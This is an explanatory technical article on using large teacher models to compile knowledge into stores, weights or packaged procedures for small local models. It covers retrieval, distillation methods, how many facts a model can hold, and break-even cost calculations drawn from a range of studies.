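# Using large teacher models to compile knowledge for small local models

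## Compiling knowledge with a large model for a small one

Large language models know more than small ones but cost more to run. Compiling means paying to run the large model only once. The large model, or *teacher*, reads a set of documents or writes out what it absorbed in training. A small model then answers questions from the result, called the *artefact*, for as long as the artefact stays current. The artefact can be a file of written facts or a changed set of weights.

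An office's staff might want to ask a model about leave rules, supplier contracts and last month's meeting minutes. If the security team won't let those documents go to a cloud service, the answers might have to come from a laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory. A large model can run on such a machine, but slowly. *The Brain That Goes Quiet* (Jo, 2026) reports about 4.5 seconds per answer from a 35-billion-parameter model, and about half a second from a 1-billion-parameter model relaying entries that a large model had written beforehand.

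The gap follows from how these models work. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers set by training. To write a token, the model runs the text so far through its weights, gets a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. It then repeats this for the next token. More weights therefore mean more memory and, other things equal, more arithmetic per token. Some large models, including Jo's, use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, which saves arithmetic, but the machine must still keep all the weights available. The *context window* is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. It has to hold the question, any accompanying passages and the answer so far. A larger window also takes more memory. Jo's small model took up 2.0 GB with a window of about 4,000 tokens and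 5.0 GB with one of about 131,000.

The small models in 2026 work of this kind mostly have between one and ten billion parameters, sometimes fewer. Jo used MiniCPM5-1B, *Beyond the Document* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) used Qwen3.5-0.8B, and *Evolve* (Hovagimian, 2026) used the 2-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. Such models write fluently but lack facts, and they are poor at signaling when they don't know something. Hovagimian's model, unaided, got 33% of 250 specialist questions right. On 250 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across 57 academic subjects, it gave a wrong answer with full confidence 28% of the time.

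### Looking up raw text instead

The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), which fetches raw passages for each question and has a model work out the answer from them. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, in which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built an index of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A retriever picked out the passages closest in meaning to the question, and a second model, the generator, used them to write an answer. On Natural Questions, a standard test of factual questions, their 400-million-parameter generator scored 44.5% using the index. An 11-billion-parameter model doing *closed-book recall*, or answering from its weights alone, scored 34.5%. People can also read the index and replace it without retraining anything.

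RAG already lets a small model beat a much larger one on facts, but the small model has to interpret the raw text itself, from scratch for every question. *RAG Deserves an Index* (Wild, Takahashi and Uraki, 2026) gives the example of using a year's worth of meeting transcripts to find out who committed to a migration deadline. The model must find the speaker, work out who "he" is several turns later, tell a promise from a quotation of somebody else's promise, and pick out the one sentence that matters.

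On weak hardware, reading the prompt takes most of the model's running time. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) reports tests of RAG on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a credit card. With three or more passages in the prompt, reading it took 89–95% of the running time. Peak memory for a 3-billion-parameter model was 5.8 GiB with one passage and 11.8 GiB with five. The answers were also worse with five passages than with three: the model declined 31% of the answerable questions instead of 13%, and the share of its answers that were correct fell from 86% to 75%. The test had only 100 answerable questions, but the results suggest that giving a small model more text may not improve its answers.

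### The compile phase and the run phase

Wild and colleagues compare RAG to an interpreter, which translates source code each time the code runs, whereas a compiler translates it once and keeps the result. They also draw a comparison with a database index, which takes extra work when data is written but means the database doesn't have to scan the whole table for every query.

In the *compile phase*, the teacher does the compute-heavy reading and writes down what it finds. For the migration question, Wild and colleagues' system would already hold a claim that Priya Shah committed to delivering the plan by 30 September, along with her words ("I'll have the migration plan ready by the end of September") and their place in the transcript. In the *run phase*, the system finds the claim when a question arrives, and the small model only has to phrase it. Nobody is waiting during the compile phase,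 so it can run overnight, on rented hardware, with as many checks and second attempts as the budget allows.

The idea of compiling knowledge in advance is older than language models. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) describes a line of work in which a program converts a set of logical statements, off-line, into a form that answers many later queries quickly. The aim there was also to spread the off-line work over all the on-line queries, and the paper notes that the on-line part could then run on simple hardware. Unlike a logical compiler, a language model that rewrites meeting minutes cannot guarantee that its output means the same as its input, which is why so much of the work on compiling goes into checking.

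Compiling has two other drawbacks. The first is that it is worthwhile only if people ask enough questions, and Wild and colleagues give a formula for how many are needed, the *break-even read count*. The second is that the run phase can answer only what somebody thought to compile. Hovagimian's system addresses this by letting the phases overlap. When the store has nothing suitable for a question, the system calls the teacher, which writes a new section on the topic for that question and later ones. On 250 specialist questions, this took 1.25 teacher calls per question with an empty store and 0.54 once the store had filled. That is a reasonable trade-off for a home user with a connection, but it doesn't suit the office laptop, which was meant never to call out.

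### Where the compiled knowledge goes

The teacher's work can end up as text in a *store*, as changes to the small model's weights, or as a packaged procedure. This choice determines who can inspect the knowledge, how it can be corrected, and what happens when a question comes in.

A store is a collection of written entries outside the small model. People can read it and edit or delete a wrong entry without changing the rest. Its weak point is lookup, because the small model may not find the right entry. Rhodes and Kang built four packages of compiled facts, each with its evidence, from an investment proposal, a fund analysis, a company's financial statements and an engineering incident report. Their 0.8-billion-parameter model answered 54% of 260 answerable questions with the packages and 20% with only the source document and the same instructions. The package reader also had extra trained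 parts for selecting and phrasing facts, so the gain is not due to the compiled text alone. On the financial statements, the small model missed all 40 questions about individual records, although a large hosted model found every one of those facts in the same package. The package held many near-identical figures, and the small model's lookup could not distinguish them.

Training the knowledge into the model's weights removes the need for a lookup. In *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), Thinking Machines describes training Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the company's internal documents. The model's score on questions about those documents rose from 18% to 43%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 85% to 45%. Mixing ordinary chat data into the training, then adding a further round with the original model as teacher, brought the scores to 41% and 83%. This recovered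 almost all of the lost instruction-following performance, but the model still failed to answer more than half of the document questions correctly, and an editor cannot open the weights and correct an error directly.

*From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) describes a variant that stores new knowledge in a separate trained memory and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. The same model serves as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the retrieved evidence. The memory learns to correct the student's predictions so that they match the teacher's. After training, the memory works without retrieval.

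A packaged procedure holds know-how more than facts. It may be an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights trained to specialise a model without changing its own weights; a *skill file*, which is written instructions that go into the context window; or a bank of corrections. *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning* (2026) describes a bank of corrections. The teacher writes guidance on problems with known answers, and the system stores it as corrections. Later, while working through a new problem, the small model retrieves the corrections that fit the point its reasoning has reached. Its weights never change, and it has no further access to the teacher.

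| | Store | Weights | Packaged procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read it? | Yes, entry by entry | No | Skill file or bank: yes. Adapter: no |
| Correcting one item | Edit or delete the entry | Train again | Edit the text, or retrain the adapter |
| Extra work per question | A lookup and a short read | None | Reading the instructions or corrections; very little for an adapter |
| Typical failure | The lookup misses | The fact did not stick, or training damaged something else | The procedure does not fit the problem |

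### Documents or the teacher's memory

A teacher can compile knowledge from documents it is given or from what it learned in training. The resulting entries may look identical, but only those compiled from documents can be checked against the text they came from.

When the teacher works from a document, every entry can include its *provenance*, a record of which source, teacher and prompt it came from, and a program can check part of that record. Wild and colleagues require a supporting quotation for each claim and search the source for that exact string. In a replay on 20 documents, the search rejected 29 of 2,724 candidate claims, 28 of them because the quotation was not in the source. The search catches invented evidence with little computation, but checking that the claim follows from the quotation takes a further judgement. An entry that also passes that judgement is *entailed*, meaning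 that the source passage fully supports it, though the source may still be wrong.

Hovagimian's teacher model writes short encyclopaedia-style sections on request, from memory. An auditor can trace any answer back to a section, but the section has no source beyond the teacher's output. For well-known subjects this works better than one might expect. Across 750 questions, 500 of them from two public trivia and search-question sets, the small model's accuracy rose from 20–33% unaided to 60–84% with the sections, which could not have happened if the sections were mostly false. On 36 of the 250 specialist questions, the section contained the right answer, but the small model misread it or made up another. The method has no way to find the false sections without consulting an outside source, in which case one might as well have compiled the sections from that source.

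For the office laptop, the teacher needs to work from the text of the supplier contracts. No teacher was trained on them, so one writing from memory can only guess at their contents.

### Distillation

*Distillation* is training a small model, called the *student*, to imitate a large one. A small model that only reads from a store is not a student.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and collaborators. They trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible answer, because the probabilities of wrong answers also carry information. For example, a picture of a BMW has a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. On a test of reading handwritten digits, their large network made 67 errors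 and a small one made 146. After training on the large network's probabilities, the same small network made 74. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied the idea to machine translation with a simpler method. They trained a teacher, had it translate the training sentences, and trained the student on those translations as if they were correct. Their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

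Kim and Rush's method, *sequence-level distillation*, needs only the teacher's text, so it works with a commercial model that returns nothing else. Its weakness is that the student is trained on the teacher's sentences but has to continue from its own when it is used. In *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) give the example of a student that takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution. The teacher's solution doesn't contain that mistake, so it doesn't show how to continue after it.

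In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates text and the teacher scores it. For each token, the teacher computes how probable that token was given the student's preceding text, and training uses these probabilities to adjust the student. Thinking Machines compares sequence-level distillation to watching a chess grandmaster play, in positions a novice will seldom reach, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your own moves. The teacher has to run throughout training and expose its token probabilities, but this still belongs to the compile phase because the teacher isn't needed once the student is deployed.

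Either way, matching probabilities calls for a measure of the gap between teacher and student. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, use it in both directions. With $P$ for the teacher's probabilities, $Q$ for the student's and $c$ for each possible next token:

$$\text{forward KL: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q)=\sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)} \qquad \text{reverse KL: } D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P)=\sum_c Q(c)\log\frac{Q(c)}{P(c)}$$

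Forward KL weights each disagreement by the teacher's probability, reverse KL by the student's. Suppose a sentence about a factory's opening can continue in only two ways, 1989 or 1998. The teacher gives each 0.5, and the student gives 0.99 to 1989 and 0.01 to 1998. With natural logarithms:

- forward: $0.5\ln(0.5/0.99)+0.5\ln(0.5/0.01)\approx 1.61$
- reverse: $0.99\ln(0.99/0.5)+0.01\ln(0.01/0.5)\approx 0.64$

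If the teacher is instead nearly certain and the student is undecided, the figures swap to 0.64 forward and 1.61 reverse. Forward KL mainly penalises a student for giving low probability to something the teacher rates as likely, while reverse KL mainly penalises it for giving high probability to something the teacher rates as unlikely.

A student with far fewer weights than its teacher cannot match it everywhere, so the direction of the KL divergence used in training affects which mistakes remain. Forward KL pushes the student to cover everything the teacher might write, which can give real probability to text the teacher would almost never produce. *MiniLLM* (2023) therefore uses reverse KL, which concentrates the student on the teacher's main answers but makes its output less varied. Agarwal and colleagues found that the better direction depends on the task.

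The direction of the KL and the source of the training text are separate choices. Agarwal and colleagues' basic on-policy method uses forward KL, and Thinking Machines uses reverse KL. For facts, the source of the text matters more. A student that gives a fact zero probability will never generate it, so the teacher can't reward it. Thinking Machines ran into this with its company documents, where the relevant tokens started at zero probability, so it trained on the documents first and then used on-policy distillation to restore the model's assistant behavior.

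## What a student learns from its teacher, and why facts lag behind reasoning

Experiments from 2023 to 2026 mostly show that a small student model learns its teacher's way of working through problems much more readily than its teacher's facts. Researchers test reasoning with tasks such as school mathematics problems, in which the model writes out its steps, and factual recall with closed-book questions, such as what year a bridge opened.

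### The 2023 attempts to copy ChatGPT

In early 2023 several groups trained small open models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT and reported that these models came close to ChatGPT itself. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Their students had 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and trained on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. ChatGPT returned only text, so the training was sequence-level distillation. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

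The students' factual knowledge had not improved. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter model got 17% right before training on the conversations and 10% after, and the 13-billion-parameter model went from 20% to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%. The students had instead learned ChatGPT's style. They wrote lists where ChatGPT wrote lists, and the share of their answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. A crowd worker who didn't know the subject could easily miss that a confident, tidy answer was wrong.

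Narrower training data worked better. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and after training on those, the two models scored 22% and 27%. Gudibande and colleagues think that light training mainly teaches a model to use knowledge it already has. That would explain the gain better than a transfer of facts from ChatGPT, because 6,000 pairs can't cover much of the test.

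They also concluded that imitation did little to improve problem solving. Later work has overturned that conclusion by showing that a small model can learn a lot of reasoning from a large one, given more training and the teacher's token probabilities. The finding about facts has held up much better.

### Distillation at different stages of training

The most detailed evidence comes from He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*. Developers now often train a language model in three stages. Pre-training covers a huge mass of general text, *mid-training* covers a smaller and better-chosen collection, and post-training turns the result into an assistant that follows instructions. The first two stages normally use next-token prediction, in which the model reads real text and each training step makes the token that actually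 came next a little more probable. Distillation adds the teacher's probabilities as a second target, with a mixing weight $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Training reduces $\mathcal{L}$. The cross-entropy term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is large when the student gives the actual next token a low probability, and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the forward or reverse KL divergence between teacher and student. At $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary next-token training, and at $\alpha=1$ the student learns only from the teacher. He et al. tried both values and three in between.

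The student was OLMo-2 1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and the teachers were the finished assistant versions of OLMo-2 with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. In the from-scratch runs, the student started with random weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. In the mid-training runs, it had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and then trained on another 60 billion. Both stages used the same mixture of web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers, mathematics and instruction-following examples, so the mixture can't explain a difference between them.

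In training from scratch, a moderate amount of forward-KL distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall with every teacher used. Recall began to fall only at higher values of $\alpha$, especially with reverse KL. In mid-training, distillation still improved reasoning, but no setting matched ordinary training on recall. With the 7-billion-parameter teacher and forward KL at $\alpha=0.5$, the student scored 58% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 40% after ordinary training, but 53.9% on the trivia questions in TriviaQA, compared with 56.7%.

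The student learned facts through distillation, but more slowly than through ordinary training. Its average score on three recall tests rose from 27.2% before mid-training to 29.0% with forward-KL distillation, compared with 30.3% with ordinary training. Both results were far below the teacher's 41.5%.

The pattern probably extends beyond OLMo-2. He and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 360-million-parameter student and a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher from SmolLM2, another open model family. The curves were noisier, but recall again suffered only in mid-training.

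### Why the teacher's signal is weak on facts

The 7-billion-parameter teacher knows many facts that the student doesn't, so ignorance isn't the explanation. He and colleagues trace the problem to *teacher entropy*, which measures how spread out the teacher's next-token probabilities are:

$$H=-\sum_c P(c)\log P(c)$$

After "three plus four equals", a good teacher puts nearly all its probability on one token, so the entropy of its prediction is close to zero. After "the factory opened in", it may spread its probability over dozens of possible years. Across 107,555 tokens from 240 training documents, entropy was lower in mathematics and instruction-following text than in web pages, encyclopaedia articles and scientific papers. A random token from the first group had lower entropy than a random token from the second about 74–83% of the time, depending on the teacher. For four models from other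 releases, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, the figure was 70–77%. In every kind of text, the teacher's top choice matched the actual next token less often as entropy rose, so high entropy was also a sign of worse guidance.

The student's own progress makes this worse. He and colleagues sorted the questions from their recall tests into five equal groups by the teacher's entropy at the first token of the answer. By the end of pre-training, a student trained without any teacher gave the right first token for 67% of the facts in the lowest-entropy group and 5% in the highest. Both models had probably seen the low-entropy facts often in their training text and the high-entropy facts rarely. So when mid-training begins, the student already knows most of the facts the teacher could teach confidently, and the facts it still lacks are mostly ones the teacher is unsure of.

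The effect on a single training step is easy to work out. Let $s$ and $t$ be the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the correct token. Ordinary training pushes that token up with a strength of $1-s$, the distance left to certainty. Forward-KL distillation replaces part of this with a push toward the teacher's probability. Leaving out the temperature setting that He and colleagues used to soften both sets of probabilities, the combined strength is

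$$(1-\alpha)(1-s)+\alpha(t-s)=(1-s)-\alpha(1-t)$$

The amount lost, $\alpha(1-t)$, grows as the teacher becomes less confident in the right answer. With $\alpha=0.5$:

- Student at 0.05, teacher at 0.95: the push is 0.925, against 0.95 in ordinary training.
- Student at 0.05, teacher also at 0.05: the push is 0.475, exactly half.
- Student at 0.60, teacher at 0.10: the push is −0.05, against 0.40, so training makes the correct answer slightly less likely.

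For the fifth of facts with the highest entropy, He and colleagues measured about half the ordinary signal. That figure depends on their choice of $\alpha=0.5$. When the teacher and student give the correct token the same probability, the teacher's part of the signal is zero and only the share $1-\alpha$ remains. At $\alpha=0.3$, that share would be 70%.

For facts, the document is therefore a better training signal than the teacher's probabilities, because it contains the right token and the teacher only estimates it. This argument applies to training the student to match the teacher's probabilities on existing text. A teacher can also write facts out as new text for the student to train on, which restores the full signal but has its own difficulties.

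### Switch Distillation

*Switch Distillation* (He et al.) addresses this problem by using the teacher only where it is confident. It sorts the tokens in each training batch by the teacher's entropy. For the 20% with the lowest entropy, the student learns from the teacher through reverse KL. For the rest, it learns from the actual text, as in ordinary training. The method averages the loss separately for each group, so each token in the smaller group counts for more. Sorting adds almost no computation, since distillation already requires the teacher's probabilities.

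The table gives average scores, in per cent, on six reasoning tests and three recall tests. The two KL rows use $\alpha=0.5$, and all the distilled students learned from the 7-billion-parameter teacher.

| Training method | Reasoning after mid-training | Recall after mid-training | Reasoning after post-training | Recall after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary next-token training | 26.1 | 30.3 | 38.5 | 27.5 |
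| Forward KL | 36.1 | 29.0 | 45.7 | 27.4 |
| Reverse KL | 38.8 | 28.5 | 44.4 | 27.2 |
| Switch Distillation | 44.7 | 29.3 | 50.6 | 28.2 |

Switch Distillation produced by far the best reasoning but lost one point of recall. By the first checkpoint, after 2.5 billion of the 60 billion tokens, its student had passed ordinary training's final reasoning score. The student of the 13-billion-parameter teacher scored somewhat lower on reasoning, at 42.1%, which fits earlier evidence that a teacher can be too far ahead of its student.

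Variants of the method suggest that entropy is the right criterion for sorting tokens. Choosing the 20% at random lowered reasoning by 6.5 points and recall by 0.8. Choosing tokens that the teacher had predicted correctly lowered them by 4.4 and 5.1. In another variant, the student learned the low-entropy tokens from the teacher's top choice alone, instead of its full set of probabilities. Recall rose by 1.3 points, slightly above ordinary training, but reasoning fell by 6.4, which might be acceptable to someone who cared mainly about facts.

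The recall gap disappears after post-training. He and colleagues put every student through the same sequence of example-based, preference-based and reinforcement training, with no further distillation. The ordinary student lost 2.8 points of recall and the Switch student lost 1.1, which left the Switch student ahead by a margin too small to rely on. The gap closed mainly because the ordinary student forgot more, so this is better evidence that distillation does no lasting harm to recall than that it teaches facts.

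The method suits organisations that train models, but it is of little direct use to the office with one laptop. It needs a teacher that exposes its probabilities and shares the student's vocabulary, and most of the training in the study ran on 32 Nvidia H200 data-centre GPUs. The training also was not meant to teach the contents of a particular set of documents, which is what the office wants.

### How many facts fit in a model

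Even with a perfect signal from its teacher, a small model can store only a limited amount of information, measured in bits. Answering a yes-or-no question takes one bit, and picking one city out of 200 takes about 7.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with invented biographies of up to 20 million people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Nearly all of these were chosen at random, so a model couldn't guess them from general patterns, and the number of bits needed to record them was easy to calculate. Models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only knowledge that a model could use, such as to answer a question about somebody's birthday,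 and not text it could merely recite.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1 billion parameters could store 2 billion bits, or 250 MB. Each of these biographies contains about 50 bits of information, so the model could store roughly 40 million of them. The same information would also fit in a 250 MB file if encoded compactly. Written out as English sentences, it would take about 13 GB, still a small part of a laptop's disk. But to learn the biographies, at roughly 75 tokens each and 1,000 exposures per biography, the model would have to process 3 trillion tokens, not far short of the 4 trillion that OLMo-2 1B had trained on before He and colleagues began mid-training.

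An office is unlikely to have more facts than the model can hold. Ten thousand facts of 50 bits each would take up 0.025% of the model's capacity. It is harder to add them reliably without making the model worse at something else, as Thinking Machines found with its company documents.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues give a higher estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* (2025). They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on strings of 64 random tokens, which have no pattern to learn. With 2,048 possible tokens, each string contains 704 bits. They measured memorised information by calculating how many fewer bits were needed to describe the strings with the trained model's help. As they added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

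Morris and colleagues count anything that makes an exact string easier to predict. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn to read English sentences and attach each attribute to a name, so that a question could retrieve it. Their estimate of 2 bits per parameter is therefore the better guide for compiled facts. Neither number holds for all language models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' approach to random labels and got about 0.8 bits per parameter.

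People often shrink a model for local use by storing each weight in fewer bits, which can further reduce its capacity for knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing weights in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter, or about 88 MB for the 1-billion-parameter model. They tried only one compression method, and others may preserve more.

How many facts a model can store also depends on the rest of its training text. When seven-eighths of the tokens were useless, capacity for facts that appeared 100 times fell by a factor of 20. For facts that appeared 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. Marking the useful passages with a special token, like putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph, cut the 20-fold loss to 2-fold. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store more than the contents of English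 Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. Real models of that size hold far less, presumably because most facts appear rarely and among a lot of other text.

### What small models score without looking anything up

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 201 models on about 1,300 factual questions, from the well known to the very obscure. Across 93 open models of known size, each tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 16 percentage points. On the fitted line, a model with 1 billion parameters scores about 24%, one with 8 billion about 39% and one with 70 billion about 54%. Among the large commercial models, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% and Claude Fable 5 80.5%. Models that often decline to answer score lower than their knowledge would allow, so the ranking at the top is rough.

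Many people expect small models to catch up as training methods improve, and they have on reasoning but not on facts. At a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. On Li's factual questions, 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 gained 0.13 points a month at a fixed size, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Li explains that better methods can compress a skill because one procedure serves many problems. A fact such as the year a particular student hacking contest started can't be worked out from anything else, so the model has to store it separately.

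Extra thinking time doesn't make up for this. Letting models reason before answering raised scores on Li's questions by an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models. Models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token don't avoid the limit either, since their knowledge tracked total size more closely than the number of weights in use.

Li's analysis doesn't separate distilled models from the rest, so the most direct comparison still comes from He and colleagues. After mid-training, their distilled students scored 53–55% on TriviaQA, compared with 76% for the 7-billion-parameter teacher.

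How well a model recalls a fact depends on how often the fact appears in training text, as well as on the model's size. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked them against public databases. Model size and the amount of published work on the topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores among 16 conventional models from 1 to 405 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, ten times as many parameters raised the score by about 0.22 within the Llama family, while ten times as much published work raised it by about 0.08 across families. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 0.054, in the range where models fill a template with invented references.

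A model may not know every fact about a famous subject. For well-documented places and institutions, Li found that models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47%, though the comparison covers only 39 questions. Thousands of texts mention a famous bridge, but few say when it opened. The notice period in a supplier contract is a more extreme case because it may appear in only one document.

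Other studies find the same split between knowledge and skill. In *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025), model size explained 81% of the variation in factual knowledge but only about half of the variation in command of language. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that knowledge kept improving with size, while most of the gain in reasoning came between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Much of that gain came from a drop in overthinking, so it may reflect that test more than reasoning in general.

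### What to train in and what to look up

For most projects, this suggests training the model in skills and keeping facts in a separate store. A small model can learn to work through a problem in steps, use an expected format and answer from the text it is given. Facts that are rare, likely to change or risky to get wrong belong in the store. It may still be worth training the model on a field's basic vocabulary, because almost every question uses it and the model needs it to understand the store's entries.

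Small models also have the most to gain from looking facts up. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, an open family of small models, with and without a relevant passage to read. On Natural Questions, the passage multiplied accuracy by 2.4 for the smallest model and by 1.9 for the largest. Every passage contained the answer, so a real system, which has to find the passage first, would gain less.

Distillation can slightly improve how faithfully a student uses a text it is given. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) trained students of 7 and 8 billion parameters on general instructions, with and without a larger teacher's probabilities, and then had them summarise news articles. Using the teacher's probabilities raised the Llama 2 student's score for whether the article supported the summary from 73.8% to 76.2% on one collection and from 86.3% to 87.7% on another.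 The gains for the other students were mostly smaller, and a few measures got worse.

A teacher's memory is a poor source of the facts a small model lacks. When Li asked GPT-5 to write factual questions at set levels of obscurity, about 82% fell in the two easiest levels regardless of the prompt, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could already answer those. Li had to take most of the harder questions from Wikidata and publication records. Much of what is compiled from a teacher's memory is therefore likely to repeat what the small model already knows, which is another reason to start from documents.

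*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) takes the division of labor to its limit by training small models on anonymised text so that they learn as few facts as possible. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way correctly answered 3.7% of the questions in LAMA, a test of factual recall, against 34.5% for the same design trained normally. When the models were given a passage to answer from, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.1 percentage points for the knowledgeless models and 12.8 for the normally trained ones. For a model that reads from a store, more reliable confidence may matter more than a few remembered facts, because the system needs some way to tell when an answer is doubtful.

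## When the one-time cost pays for itself

Compiling pays off once the savings on individual questions add up to more than the cost of building the artefact and keeping it current. Wild and colleagues turn this into a formula with six quantities:

- $N$, the number of documents to compile
- $c_c$, the cost of compiling one document
- $W$, the number of changes to the documents over the period in question
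- $c_m$, the cost of updating the store after one change
- $c_q$, the cost of answering one question from raw text
- $c_r$, the cost of answering one question from the store

If people ask $R$ questions, working from raw text costs $Rc_q$. Compiling costs $Nc_c+Wc_m$ however many questions arrive, plus $Rc_r$ for the answers. The break-even read count is the value of $R$ at which the two totals are equal:

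$$R^*=\frac{Nc_c+Wc_m}{c_q-c_r}$$

The number of questions needed to break even is the cost of building the store divided by the amount saved on each question by answering from the store instead of from raw text. If an answer from the store costs at least as much as one from raw text, no number of questions will recover the cost of building the store.

The formula does not account for differences in quality between the two answers. Compiling may be worthwhile well below $R^*$ if the small model answers better from the store, and may not be worthwhile even above $R^*$ if it answers worse.

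### 500 interview transcripts

Wild and colleagues tested this on transcripts of 500 broadcast interviews. The teacher, Kimi K2.6, wrote claims with supporting quotations, and the team found exact matches for the quotations behind 69,746 of them. For each of 499 questions, the answering model received either compiled claims or passages of raw transcript split by length, speaker or meaning. The claims did better than the passages in all 32 combinations of answering model and reading budget.

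With a budget of 2,048 tokens for claims, the model answered 85.2% of the questions correctly, reading about 2,200 tokens per question. Its best score from plain passages was 72.5%, which took about 16,300 tokens per question. With only 256 tokens of claims, it scored 69.5%, higher than with any of the plain-passage methods at 2,048 tokens.

As the amount of raw text grew, the model's reading accuracy fell from 81% to 73%. This decline, rather than retrieval, was the main problem with the passages.

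A much stronger retrieval pipeline did about as well as the claims. A language model first wrote a short introduction to each passage, naming the people and things it referred to. The system then searched by both meaning and keyword, and another model, called a *reranker*, ordered the results. This pipeline got 439 of the 499 questions right (88.0%), against 425 for the claims, a gap that chance could easily produce ($p=0.20$). The claims had led by 92 to 88 on an earlier development sample, so the two are best treated as tied. The pipeline used about 47,700 tokens per question, 21 times as many as the claims. Without the reranker, it scored 75.6%.

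Compiling took an average of 48,200 tokens of reading and 4,500 of writing per transcript in a replay of 20, which comes to about 26.3 million tokens for all 500. Answering from the claims saved about 45,500 tokens per question compared with the strong pipeline, so

$$R^*\approx\frac{26{,}300{,}000}{45{,}500}\approx 580$$

The documents never changed during the study, so $W$ was zero. The sum also leaves out the tokens the pipeline used on its own introductions, and counting them would lower the figure. Against the best plain passages, the saving is only about 14,100 tokens and break-even takes around 1,900 questions, but the claims also produce 13 more correct answers per hundred questions.

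Kimi K2.6 both wrote the claims and graded the answers, and a model may well give higher grades to answers built from its own phrasing. Wild and colleagues are having people check the grades and call the result preliminary until that is done. The tie depends on the grading, though the token counts don't, and the figure of 580 means little without the tie.

### The same sum in dollars

Token counts are a poor measure of cost, because a token from one model can cost many times as much as a token from another. Wild and colleagues put the cost of compiling all 500 transcripts at about $32. Their study did not price the questions, so the calculation below takes its prices per question from *Ingest-Time Fact Compilation for Cost-Efficient and Reliable Question Answering over Revised Corpora* (Wild, Takahashi and Uraki, 2026), which used synthetic business records. The calculation is only an illustration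 because it mixes two studies.

In that test, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap hosted model, cost $0.00010 per question when it read a compiled record and $0.00142 when it read raw records. The larger DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.01851 per question on raw records. The table compares the break-even points based on these costs with those based on tokens.

| Alternative to compiling | Cost of compiling | Saving per question | Break-even |
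|---|---|---|---|
| Strong retrieval pipeline | 26.3 million tokens | 45,500 tokens | about 580 questions |
| Best plain passages | 26.3 million tokens | 14,100 tokens | about 1,900 |
| Cheap model reading raw text | $32 | $0.00132 | about 24,000 |
| Dearer model reading raw text | $32 | $0.01841 | about 1,700 |

Both DeepSeek models read roughly 10,000 tokens per raw question and 453 with the compiled record, so in tokens, compiling breaks even at about 2,800 questions for either model. The break-even point in dollars depends on each model's token price. The teacher's tokens cost about $1.20 per million on average and Flash's cost about 15 cents, so each token saved on Flash is worth about an eighth of a teacher token, and break-even takes more than eight times as many questions. Each token saved on Pro is worth more than a teacher token, so its break-even point is lower in dollars than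 in tokens.

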